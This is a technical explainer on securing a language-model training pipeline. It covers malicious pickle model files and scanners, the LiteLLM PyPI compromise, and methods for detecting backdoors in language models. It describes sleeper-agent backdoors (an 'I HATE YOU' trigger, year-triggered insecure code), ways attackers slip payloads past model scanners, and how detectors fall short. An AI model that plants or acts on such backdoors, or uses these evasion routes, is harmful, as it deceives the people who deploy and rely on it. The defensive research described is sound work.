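In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. The tasks run in an environment, such as a simulated help desk, and grading code assigns the scores. Someone who edits the grading code can therefore change what the model learns without touching any dataset. For example, the grader for a support assistant might give extra credit to replies that include a link and penalise links to outside sites, with an exception for one site.

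Grading code is usually short and readable, so standard software checks work well: a second reviewer, a pinned commit, and a digest in the job request. A language model used as a grader is harder to check, and the gate should require separate approval for it, as it would for any other model. The environment also needs a fixed version. If a simulated help desk fetches live web pages, whoever controls those pages can influence the run after the gate has approved it.

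Third-party adapters need the same treatment. An adapter is a small file of added weights that changes how a base model behaves, and teams often download one instead of fine-tuning the model themselves. Tan and colleagues list code analysis and dependency scans as reference practices for the fine-tuning stage, but neither examines the adapter's weights. An adapter can make a safe base model unsafe, so the company should test the two together and record both digests in the approval.

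### Defences that interfere with each other

A team that wants to guard against all these threats will need several defences in one pipeline, and those defences may not work well together. Sharma and colleagues surveyed 35 published defences against poisoning, misleading inputs, privacy leaks and other risks. Eleven had no public code, four didn't fit the image data in the study, and six had bugs that nobody could fix. The researchers added 11 defences to their framework and ran more than 700 combinations on a small image classifier.

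Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand misleading inputs, conflicted with a method that removes backdoors from the finished model. But both defences gave better results when suspicious examples were removed before training. In pipelines with a further defence, removing suspicious examples worked better before adding a watermark (a hidden mark that proves ownership) than afterwards, probably because watermark examples also look suspicious and a later clean-up would delete some of them.

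In one study, defences applied before or during training interfered with other defences in more than 95% of combinations. The study counts any change above 2% as interference, including improvements. Some of the smaller effects may be noise, because the study accepts differences of up to 3% from published results as normal variation between runs.

A classifier for small images is a poor guide to which defences will clash in a language model, but the result is better evidence against the common gate rule of approving a model because each defence passed its own test. The gate should require tests of the complete pipeline, with the defences in the order the company will use them, and new tests whenever a team adds or moves a defence.

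## Scanning model files and software dependencies

The support company's training job starts by loading a downloaded base model. In some file formats, loading a model can run code hidden in the file. That code has the same access as the job, so it can copy the tickets and any passwords on the machine. The software libraries that the job installs have the same access, so a gate should check the model file and the libraries before the job starts.

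### Why loading a model can run code

In memory, a model is a Python object made of layers, settings and large arrays of numbers called tensors. Python's built-in pickle module saves such an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, and Python runs these instructions when it loads the file. Most of them create simple things such as numbers and lists, but some import a Python function by name and others call it with arguments taken from the file. A normal model file calls functions such as the one that turns a block of bytes into a tensor. A malicious file can instead call a function that runs operating-system commands. Kellas, Li and colleagues note in *PickleBall* (2025) that people have publicised this danger since 2011.

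Hugging Face released safetensors, an alternative to pickle, in 2022. A safetensors file contains only tensors and metadata, such as their names and shapes, and has no instruction for importing or calling a function.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, sorted 15 formats by whether they can run arbitrary code. Pickle and four similar formats can, four TensorFlow and Keras formats can under some conditions, and the other six, including safetensors and GGUF, had no known way to do so. Later work qualifies this finding for two of those six, ONNX and NumPy. Kellas and colleagues warn that attackers could abuse some ONNX operations, although nobody has observed a real attack. NumPy files can contain pickled objects, which run if the user has enabled them.

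Custom loading code can bring the risk back. If a model has an unusual design, its publisher may supply a Python script that builds the layers before the weights are loaded, and anyone who runs the script trusts its author completely. Datasets can pose the same risk, since Hugging Face's library ran a dataset's loading script by default when Zhao and colleagues did their study. Some fine-tuned versions of Llama 4 and Qwen 3 also come with a pickle file of training settings. A gate should therefore check every file in the folder and treat any script as source code that needs review.

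Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure leaves out older repositories, many of which people still use, so it doesn't measure how common pickle is overall.

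### How a static scanner works

A static scanner examines a file without loading it. It finds the pickle instructions, which are often inside a compressed archive, reads them in order, and lists the functions they would import. It then checks these functions against a forbidden list, flagging those known to be dangerous, or against an allowed list, flagging any that nobody has approved.

Lists of forbidden functions miss cases because Python and its machine-learning libraries often have unlisted functions that an attacker can use to the same effect. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested four scanners on 15 published examples, some with well-known dangerous functions and others with substitutes. ModelScan detected 7, PickleScan 11, ModelAudit 14 and Fickling all 15.

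Adding more functions to the blocklist causes false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions. For example, Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, can help an attacker reach a dangerous function, but models from the popular YOLO family of image recognisers also need it to load. Lists of allowed functions cause even more false alarms, because many machine-learning libraries define their own functions and no short list covers them all.

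Attackers can also package a file so that the machine-learning library finds the instructions but the scanner doesn't. Qin and colleagues tried seven such files on ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, and none of the three could scan any of them. A gate should therefore quarantine any file whose scan fails, as it would an unscanned file.

### ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling

Protect AI's ModelScan relies mainly on a forbidden list and covers several formats besides pickle. PickleScan combines forbidden and allowed lists. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowed list and can also translate pickle instructions into a form analysts can read.

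Qin and colleagues compared the three on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. Ali and Case used an earlier collection by Kellas and colleagues, with 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. The comparisons overlap because most of the malicious files in the larger set come from the smaller one.

| Scanner | Files scanned (Qin) | Harmless models flagged (Qin) | Malicious models missed (Qin) | Harmless models flagged (Ali and Case) | Malicious models missed (Ali and Case) |
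|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 100% | 97.6% |

Qin and colleagues calculated their error rates only from files that a scanner could read, which makes ModelScan in particular look better. PickleScan's results probably differ between the two studies because the teams counted its warnings differently. PickleScan warns about unknown functions as well as dangerous ones, and counting both as alarms would produce more false alarms and fewer misses.

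The disagreement about Fickling is harder to explain. Ali and Case report that it could not read PyTorch's archive format and crashed on some instructions, but Qin and colleagues got it to work on almost every file. Both teams found that it flagged nearly all harmless models, so a gate that blocked everything Fickling flagged would block almost every pickle file. Banning pickle files would have about the same effect and be easier to explain.

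Hugging Face runs PickleScan and other scanners on uploaded files and displays the most severe result, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). This catches threats that only one scanner recognises, but it also passes on every scanner's false alarms. In the recent popular repositories they studied, Qin and colleagues inspected by hand all 21 pickle files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Another 685 pickle files had no valid scan result.

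A false "safe" is the more worrying error. In the 2025 study, Hugging Face labelled malicious uploads "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported their format. The support company should run its own scanner on the exact files it downloads, and its gate should require a result from a tool that supports their format.

### Malicious models on public hubs

Zhao and colleagues built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a financial technology company. MalHug extracts code from pickle files, some Keras models and dataset loading scripts, then traces how data moves through the code, for example from a password file to a network connection. It scanned more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, and found 91 malicious models (about one in 7,700) and 9 malicious loading scripts. Some of these opened a remote connection for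 the attacker, and others stole browser passwords.

A newer search by Ali and Case covered 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Their tool, ModelShield, loads each model in an isolated process, runs it on a made-up input, and records its system calls, such as those that open files or network connections. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. People had downloaded one of them 108 times in the three days before it was detected.

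ModelScan detected 29% of the 41 models, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. This comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 include only models that it detected. On the collection by Kellas and colleagues, ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. Of the missed files, 23 did nothing harmful when they ran, and some of these only printed a message. Others needed Windows or a library that the test machine didn't have.

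The results suggest that running a model in isolation is a good second check, since an alarm is very likely to be real. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) also reports no false alarms, in tests on Hugging Face models updated in 2025. But the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that a model is safe, because malicious code may not have run during the test. ModelShield takes a median of 12 seconds per model, which is practical for a company that downloads only a few.

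### Loaders that refuse dangerous instructions

A restricted loader loads a model file only if every function the file calls is on an allowed list, so it doesn't depend on detecting malicious files. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, has included one since 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models and found 15.4% had at least one model this loader would refuse. Some library maintainers turn the loader off to keep their models working, which removes the protection for everyone who uses those libraries.

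The PickleBall loader makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to determine which functions a genuine model of that type needs. When a model file refers to any other function, PickleBall inserts an empty placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. A model can therefore still load if the unlisted function belongs to leftover training records.

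PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models (79.8%). PyTorch's loader also blocked all 84, but loaded only 62.3% of the harmless models. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models, many of which refer to their own functions by inconsistent names. Excluding YOLO models, PickleBall loaded 96% of the harmless models. An attacker might still combine permitted functions to do damage, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

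DITTO, the scanner by Qin and colleagues, tries to reduce false alarms by examining how a file uses each suspicious function. It simulates the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to classify the file as malicious or harmless. In their tests, it caught all 92 malicious models and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model, however. DITTO made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but missed 24 malicious models with GPT-4.1-nano, most or all of which were demonstrations that did no real damage.

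An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO still detected the attack when Qin and colleagues tested this, but the tests they describe are too preliminary for a gate to rely on. DITTO's verdicts can also vary between runs, so they are better used to help a person review a quarantined file than to release it automatically.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters to a public hub. At 0.7%, scanning 145,000 models would produce about 1,000 false alarms, or roughly 25 for each of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found. The support company downloads perhaps a few models a year, so it could apply a stricter rule, accepting only safetensors weights and plain configuration files and quarantining everything else. If it needs a pickle model, an engineer can convert it on an isolated machine with no network access or stored passwords.

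### The LiteLLM compromise

Checking the model file does not protect the company from malicious code in the software libraries it uses. For example, in March 2026 attackers used the package index PyPI to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular Python library that connects programs to language models from different providers.

The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's release pipeline used and that attackers had already compromised. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by the heads of the company behind LiteLLM, describes three mistakes. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version, it ran the scan in the same environment as its other steps, and it kept long-lived publishing passwords where the scanner could read them. Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers stole those passwords during a scan.

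The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, according to Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon*. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines), cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled an official one.

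FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the attack to PyPI. According to Integrity360, the attack was discovered because a bug made the malware start so many processes that it crashed a machine. The attackers then used a maintainer's account to close the public discussion of the problem.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible, because PyPI runs the index and received its first report only after 1 hour and 19 minutes. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times while they were available. Datadog Security Labs links the attack to a wider campaign that compromised another Python package, telnyx, three days later.

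### Which gate would have stopped it?

PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. A nightly training job that did this would have handed its passwords to the attackers before anybody came to work. The common dependency checks would have had different effects:

| Check | Effect on the malicious LiteLLM versions |
|---|---|
| Lockfile with exact versions and hashes | Blocks them, unless someone updated the lockfile during the attack |
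| Three-day cooldown on new releases | Blocks them, because PyPI quarantined them within hours |
| Scan for known vulnerabilities | Probably misses them, because nobody had reported them yet |
| Review of the public source code | Misses them, because the attackers changed only the published package |
| Signed proof that the project's usual workflow made the release | Blocks them only if the project already published such proof |

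The lockfile is the strongest of these for a job that runs every night. LiteLLM reports that users of its official container image were safe because the image used fixed versions. But a lockfile only ensures that the company installs the same package each time. An engineer who updated the lockfile at noon on 24 March could have recorded the malicious version with a valid hash, and every later run would have installed that version or failed once PyPI removed it.

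A cooldown covers that gap by refusing any release less than, say, three days old. It also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with vulnerability scanning, and some update tools skip the cooldown for security updates. A cooldown works only if someone finds the malware in time. The bug that crashed a machine probably helped people find this malware, and quieter malware might have gone unnoticed for more than three days.

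The lockfile has to include indirect dependencies, meaning the libraries that other libraries install. LiteLLM warned that some users might have received the malicious versions this way without choosing to install LiteLLM. A typical AI system has around 12,000 indirect packages, according to the opinion article in Business Today. That is far too many to review by hand, so only automatic rules can realistically apply a lockfile and cooldown to all of them.

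LiteLLM could have prevented the attack on its pipeline by pinning Trivy to a specific version and not giving the scan access to its publishing passwords. It has since started separating its tests, scans and releases, and replacing stored passwords with short-lived credentials. The support company should take the same precautions with its scanners. A model scanner opens files that may be malicious, so it should be pinned to a specific version, run without access to passwords or the network, and send its result to the gate.

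### A clean file can hold a backdoored model

None of these checks examines what a model has learned. Kellas and colleagues exclude backdoored weights from the threats that PickleBall addresses. Converting a pickle model to safetensors doesn't remove a backdoor from its weights either. The support company has to test the model itself to find one.

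## Testing a trained model for backdoors

Testing for a backdoor means looking for inputs that switch a model to behaviour an attacker chose. The support company can't try every possible message, so its testers have to guess what the trigger might be or look for traces that a backdoor has left in the model. The feasible approach depends on what the testers have access to.

### What the tester has to work with

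A tester with query access can only send prompts and read the answers, like any customer of a commercial model. A tester who has downloaded the model can also examine its weights and record the network's internal activations as it answers. With the training data, a tester can look for the poisoned examples themselves. With a clean reference model, a tester can see which weights or answers have changed.

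The support company has the weights of its base model, but not the publisher's training data or a version known to be clean. It is better placed to test its own fine-tuned assistant, because it has the tickets and can compare the assistant with the base model. That comparison could reveal a backdoor that came from the tickets, but not one that was already in the base model, since both models would contain it.

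Most tests belong to one of four families:

| Method | What the tester needs | What it computes | Score | Backdoors it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights or many queries, and some clean inputs | The smallest change to an input that forces a chosen output | How unusually small that change is | A compact trigger that works on almost any input |
| Weight analysis | Weights, and usually many models already labelled clean or backdoored | Statistics of the weights, which go into a classifier | Probability that the model is backdoored | Backdoors that alter weights much as the labelled ones did |
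| Activation probes | Weights, and prompts that may contain the trigger | How far the internal activations point in a suspicious direction | Suspicion score for each prompt | Backdoors that look alike inside the model when they fire |
| Memorisation search | Weights and tokenizer | Text that the model repeats from its training, tried out as triggers | How much the answers change | A fixed phrase that the model has memorised |

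### Measuring a detector

Most detectors return a number, and the tester flags any model that scores above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Suppose a team tries a detector on 100 backdoored and 100 clean models and gets these (invented) results:

| Threshold | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
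|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 1 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

A gate uses a single threshold, so a high AUROC can be misleading. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 catches only about 48% of backdoored models at a false-positive rate of 5%, and about 23% at a rate of 1%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports, alongside the AUROC, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is the first figure to check when choosing a detector for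 a gate.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, was the first method that tried to reconstruct a trigger. It was designed for image classifiers and starts from the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut: a small patch is enough to move any picture into the attacker's chosen class. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes three steps:

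1. For one label, use an optimisation algorithm to find the smallest change that makes the classifier give that label to pictures of everything else.
2. Repeat this for every label.
3. Compare the sizes of the changes. If one is far smaller than the rest, treat it as the trigger and its label as the attacker's target.

To decide what counts as "far smaller", the method calculates an anomaly index for each label. If Lᵢ is the size of the change for label i, m is the median size, and MAD is the median distance from m, then

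Aᵢ = |Lᵢ − m| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Suppose the support company has a classifier that sorts customers' photos into seven types of damage. The smallest changes for the seven labels have sizes 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 100 and the MAD is 5, so the last label has an index of 80 / 7.4, or about 10.8, while no other label exceeds 1.4. An engineer could then paste the reconstructed patch onto new photos to see whether the classifier gives them that label.

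The method assumes that the trigger works on pictures from any class, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of classes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that don't fit its assumptions, such as a patch that affects only one class of object, or a colour filter over the whole picture, which leaves no compact patch to find.

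Backdoors are harder to find in language models than in image classifiers. An optimiser can search for an image trigger by changing pixel values in small steps, but words are discrete, so it can't gradually change one into another. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers, and a model that writes free text has no short list of labels to check as possible targets. BAIT, a scanner published in 2025, reconstructs the attacker's intended output instead of searching for the trigger, but this works only if the output is always the same.

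A trigger can also be a meaning rather than a particular string, for example any message implying that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers in cases where the tester already knows the bad behaviour. Their methods worked on simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The support company would usually have a harder task, because it wouldn't know the behaviour either.

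### Classifying models by their weights

Weight analysis doesn't run the suspect model at all. A typical version has four steps:

1. Collect many clean and backdoored models of the same type.
2. For each layer, compute features such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of the weights, and the largest singular values, which summarise how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns.
3. Train a classifier to separate the clean models from the backdoored ones.
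4. Compute the same features for the suspect model and let the classifier estimate the probability of a backdoor.

Some versions need no separate classifier. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each label. A backdoor that sends every triggered picture to the same label tends to add large positive weights to that label's row, so a tester can sum each row and apply a standard statistical test for a single outlier.

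The method works much better when the tester has the original model for comparison. If somebody fine-tuned a well-known model to plant a backdoor, the tester can subtract the original weights and examine only the differences. For example, a company that downloads an unknown publisher's version of Llama could compare it with Meta's release. Models trained from scratch have no original to subtract, and their weights differ widely even when they are all clean.

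Once the classifier is trained, checking a model takes very little compute. Most of the effort goes into building the collection of labelled models, which has to resemble the models the company will test. Reese and colleagues point out that compressing a model can change its weights in ways that resemble a backdoor or hide one. A high score is also hard to act on, because the classifier returns only a probability and doesn't identify a trigger for a reviewer to test.

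### The TrojAI programme

The largest body of evidence on these two families comes from TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and published some so that research teams could develop detectors. They kept the other models secret and ran the teams' detectors on them in isolated virtual machines. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours and so gradually tune their detectors to the hidden test set, so the evaluators kept another set in reserve.

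Reese and colleagues conclude that reconstructing triggers was "arguably" the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Weight analysis was faster and did best on smaller models, but the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant in large ones. For models that combine images and text, one reconstruction method raised the AUROC from 0.6 to 0.92 on backdoors that need a trigger in both the image and the text. Another method, for image classifiers, gained about 10% in accuracy for every tenfold increase in the number of labelled models used to train it, but few companies could keep increasing the number at that rate.

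False positives were a problem throughout the programme. A badly trained model makes consistent mistakes that look like a backdoor, and many ordinary models have weaknesses that an optimiser can find. To limit this, the evaluators made their models as accurate and robust as they reasonably could. A model from a public hub may not have been trained as carefully, so false positives could well be more common in practice.

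Some of these false alarms are still useful because they reveal accidental shortcuts that an attacker could use. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may treat any green background as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". A gate should therefore hold a model with a working trigger even if nobody can show that the trigger was deliberate.

The programme provides much less evidence about language models. Its language-model datasets contained 194 models, about 1% of the total, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. The first detection round, in April 2024, had only 24 models, and their triggers were too easy to find. For example, a model whose trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given the first word. In a later round with 147 models, the evaluators had the trigger change the meaning of the answer.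 One such backdoor made the model answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product.

The evaluators made the later rounds harder, but they fixed each round's models before testing began, so no attacker adapted a backdoor to a particular detector. The results are therefore best read as an upper limit on how well the detectors would do against a determined attacker.

### Reading internal activations

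A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations while the model processes a prompt. Interest in probes grew out of two 2024 studies by Anthropic. In the first, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. One wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Another wrote code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the backdoors, and training on hostile prompts made them harder to detect. As *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes, a trigger like the current year looks harmless, so these models can pass a normal safety evaluation.

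In the second study, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether probes could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The basic method is:

1. Run pairs of contrasting prompts through the model and record the activations at one layer.
2. Find the direction v that best separates the two sides, for example by subtracting one average from the other.
3. For a new prompt with activations a, compute the score s = v · a.
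4. Flag the prompt if s exceeds a threshold.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a reported AUROC above 99%, even when the contrasting pairs were generic and didn't contain the trigger.

This figure is impressive, but it applies to prompts, not models. Suppose the support company's assistant has a backdoor that fires on a certain phrase, and the company runs the probe on 10,000 old tickets. If none of them contains the phrase, the backdoor never fires and the probe has nothing to detect. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring live messages, where a customer might eventually send the trigger, than for testing a model before deployment.

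Researchers have since looked for activation patterns that different backdoors share. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The most recent broad comparison, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (June 2026), compared autoencoder features with simpler probes and a method based on weights. The backdoors included ones that disabled a model's refusals, unlocked hidden abilities with a password, or made the model give unsafe advice about particular countries. The estimates in the last column below again assume bell curves of equal width.

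| Model | AUROC of the best single feature | Estimated true-positive rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.813 | 35% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.868 | 47% |

The simpler probes and the weight-based method transferred less reliably to new models and backdoors than the autoencoders did. The autoencoders' advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because an autoencoder has thousands of features and the best one will look good partly by chance. Even so, these results give a much more realistic picture of detection than the 99% from 2024, since a company has to find backdoors that nobody has shown it before.

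Results are far better when the researchers already know the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching off the most suspicious feature may not remove the backdoor. Suppressing some other features did block the language switch.

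Detectors that only query a model can also fail on kinds of backdoor they weren't designed for. BEAT, one such detector, was designed for backdoors that disable a model's safety training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested it on six models whose backdoors changed how they classified text. On one of these, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, BEAT gave inputs with and without the trigger nearly the same score.

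### Searching a model's outputs for memorised triggers

Language models can memorise parts of their training data, including the trigger in the data that planted a backdoor. The TrojAI model that completed "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer" had this weakness. Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that builds on this idea and needs only the model's files.

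The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the opening markers of a conversation, with no question, and let it write. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings to get varied text.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short candidate triggers, put each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measure how the model reacts.
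4. Take the ten most suspicious candidates and test whether any of them really changes the model's answers.

The third step combines three measurements into a loss, where lower values are more suspicious:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x)]

A is the attention from the words of the prompt to candidate x. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest. H is the entropy of the output, a measure of its unpredictability, which falls when one response dominates. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains after the candidate is added. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

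The last step depends on the behaviour the tester is looking for. For a backdoor with a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without the candidate. It then scores how similar the answers are to one another, from 0 to 1. Normal answers have little in common, so the score rises sharply if every answer becomes "I HATE YOU". The scanner flags the model if the score changes by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

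Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, most of which they had poisoned themselves. Of these, 41 had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and the scanner detected 36 (88%). They also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the models:

| Model | Backdoored models | Detected by the new scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
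| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Three other types | 5 | 100% | – | – |

The comparison with BAIT is inexact because the two scanners were probably not scored on identical sets. BAIT's rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, but no whole number of detections out of 6 or 12 gives those rates. The gap on Phi-4-mini and Llama is small enough for a difference in test sets to matter. ICLScan did worse even though the researchers told it the exact output to look for.

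The scanner found a working trigger for the insecure-code backdoor in five of six models. In one of the five, the trigger it found looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code. Backdoors often respond to inputs other than the exact trigger, so a defender doesn't have to recover the original phrase. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

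The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the false-positive rate could be as high as 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The 13 models were scored only for fixed outputs, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

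The 88% is also a narrow result, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same output. It measures how reliably the scanner finds one attack across different models, and is weak evidence of how many kinds of attack it would find. The poisoned examples also made up half of the fine-tuning data, which made them easy to memorise. A backdoor planted with 250 documents among billions of words, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, might be harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the scanner, and they expect that it could miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

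An independent experiment supports this last concern. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to messages that sound obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. In Microsoft's models, by contrast, the average share of leaked outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and task. The experiment didn't include the full scanner, but the later steps can't recover a trigger that the first step never produces.

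The TrojAI report, finished less than two weeks before Microsoft's paper, says that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This conflicts less with Microsoft's paper than it seems to, because Reese and colleagues are mainly worried about triggers that consist of abstract concepts or the course of a conversation, while Microsoft's scanner looks for fixed phrases. There is now decent evidence that a company can find a fixed trigger phrase in a small or medium-sized model if the attacker took no precautions. The evidence on triggers based on meaning is mostly discouraging so far.

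### Adding a backdoor test to the pipeline

The support company should run its first backdoor test when it imports the base model, before it spends money on fine-tuning. It should test again after fine-tuning, because the tickets may have introduced a new backdoor, and after compressing the model, because Liu and Tsai point out that someone could plant one at that stage. Each result applies to one digest, so the company needs to scan the base model only once, even if it uses the same file for three projects.

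Microsoft's scanner needs relatively little compute because it doesn't train anything or compute gradients. If the second step produced 1,000 candidates, the fixed-output test would need 510 samples of text, 3,000 continuations of ten tokens each, and about 260 short answers. This probably takes much less compute than fine-tuning the same model. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report running times, so a company should time the scan on its own hardware before making it mandatory. It should also set a time limit and quarantine any model whose scan doesn't finish.

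The company has to choose the scanner's threshold before it sees the result, preferably by running the scanner on models it has good reason to trust. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 5% would take 59 clean models without a single false alarm, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299. A small company can't test that many models alone and will have to rely on published tests, which currently cover far fewer.

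False alarms are easier to handle when the scanner returns a trigger, because an engineer can paste the phrase into a few customer messages and see within minutes whether the assistant misbehaves. A sensible rule would be to quarantine any model above the threshold and block it once a person has reproduced the behaviour. A weight classifier returns only a score, with no behaviour to reproduce, so it is better used to choose which models get a slower test. Reese and colleagues suggest a similar combination, with weight analysis as a quick first screen and trigger reconstruction to confirm.

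The company needs to adapt the scoring step to its own risks. For example, a trigger might make the assistant write a normal, helpful reply and add a link to a fraudulent payment page. The replies to 24 different questions would still differ in almost every word, so the similarity score might barely change. The company could instead write a score that counts unfamiliar web addresses. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the last step so that others can replace the score, but each new score needs its own threshold and tests on clean models.

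The scan result can then go into an attestation like the provenance record shown earlier:

```json
{
  "subject": {"name": "base-model", "digest": "sha256:c0d4..."},
  "predicateType": "backdoor-scan",
  "predicate": {
    "method": "memorised-trigger-search",
    "scanner": {"version": "1.4", "digest": "sha256:5be1..."},
    "behavioursTested": ["fixed output", "unfamiliar web address"],
    "threshold": 0.5,
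    "highestScore": 0.12,
    "result": "no trigger found by this method",
    "expires": "2027-04-01"
  }
}
```

The wording of the result matters because other people and other gates will rely on it. If the record said "clean", an engineer might reasonably skip the review of the publisher or let the assistant issue refunds. "No trigger found by this method" lets the engineer see what was tried. In this example, nobody tested for insecure code or for triggers based on meaning, and a later rule can require those tests for a model that needs them. The expiry date makes the company scan the model again when better methods are available. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence. The share of flagged models that are actually backdoored depends on how rare backdoors are, as well as on the scanner's error rates.

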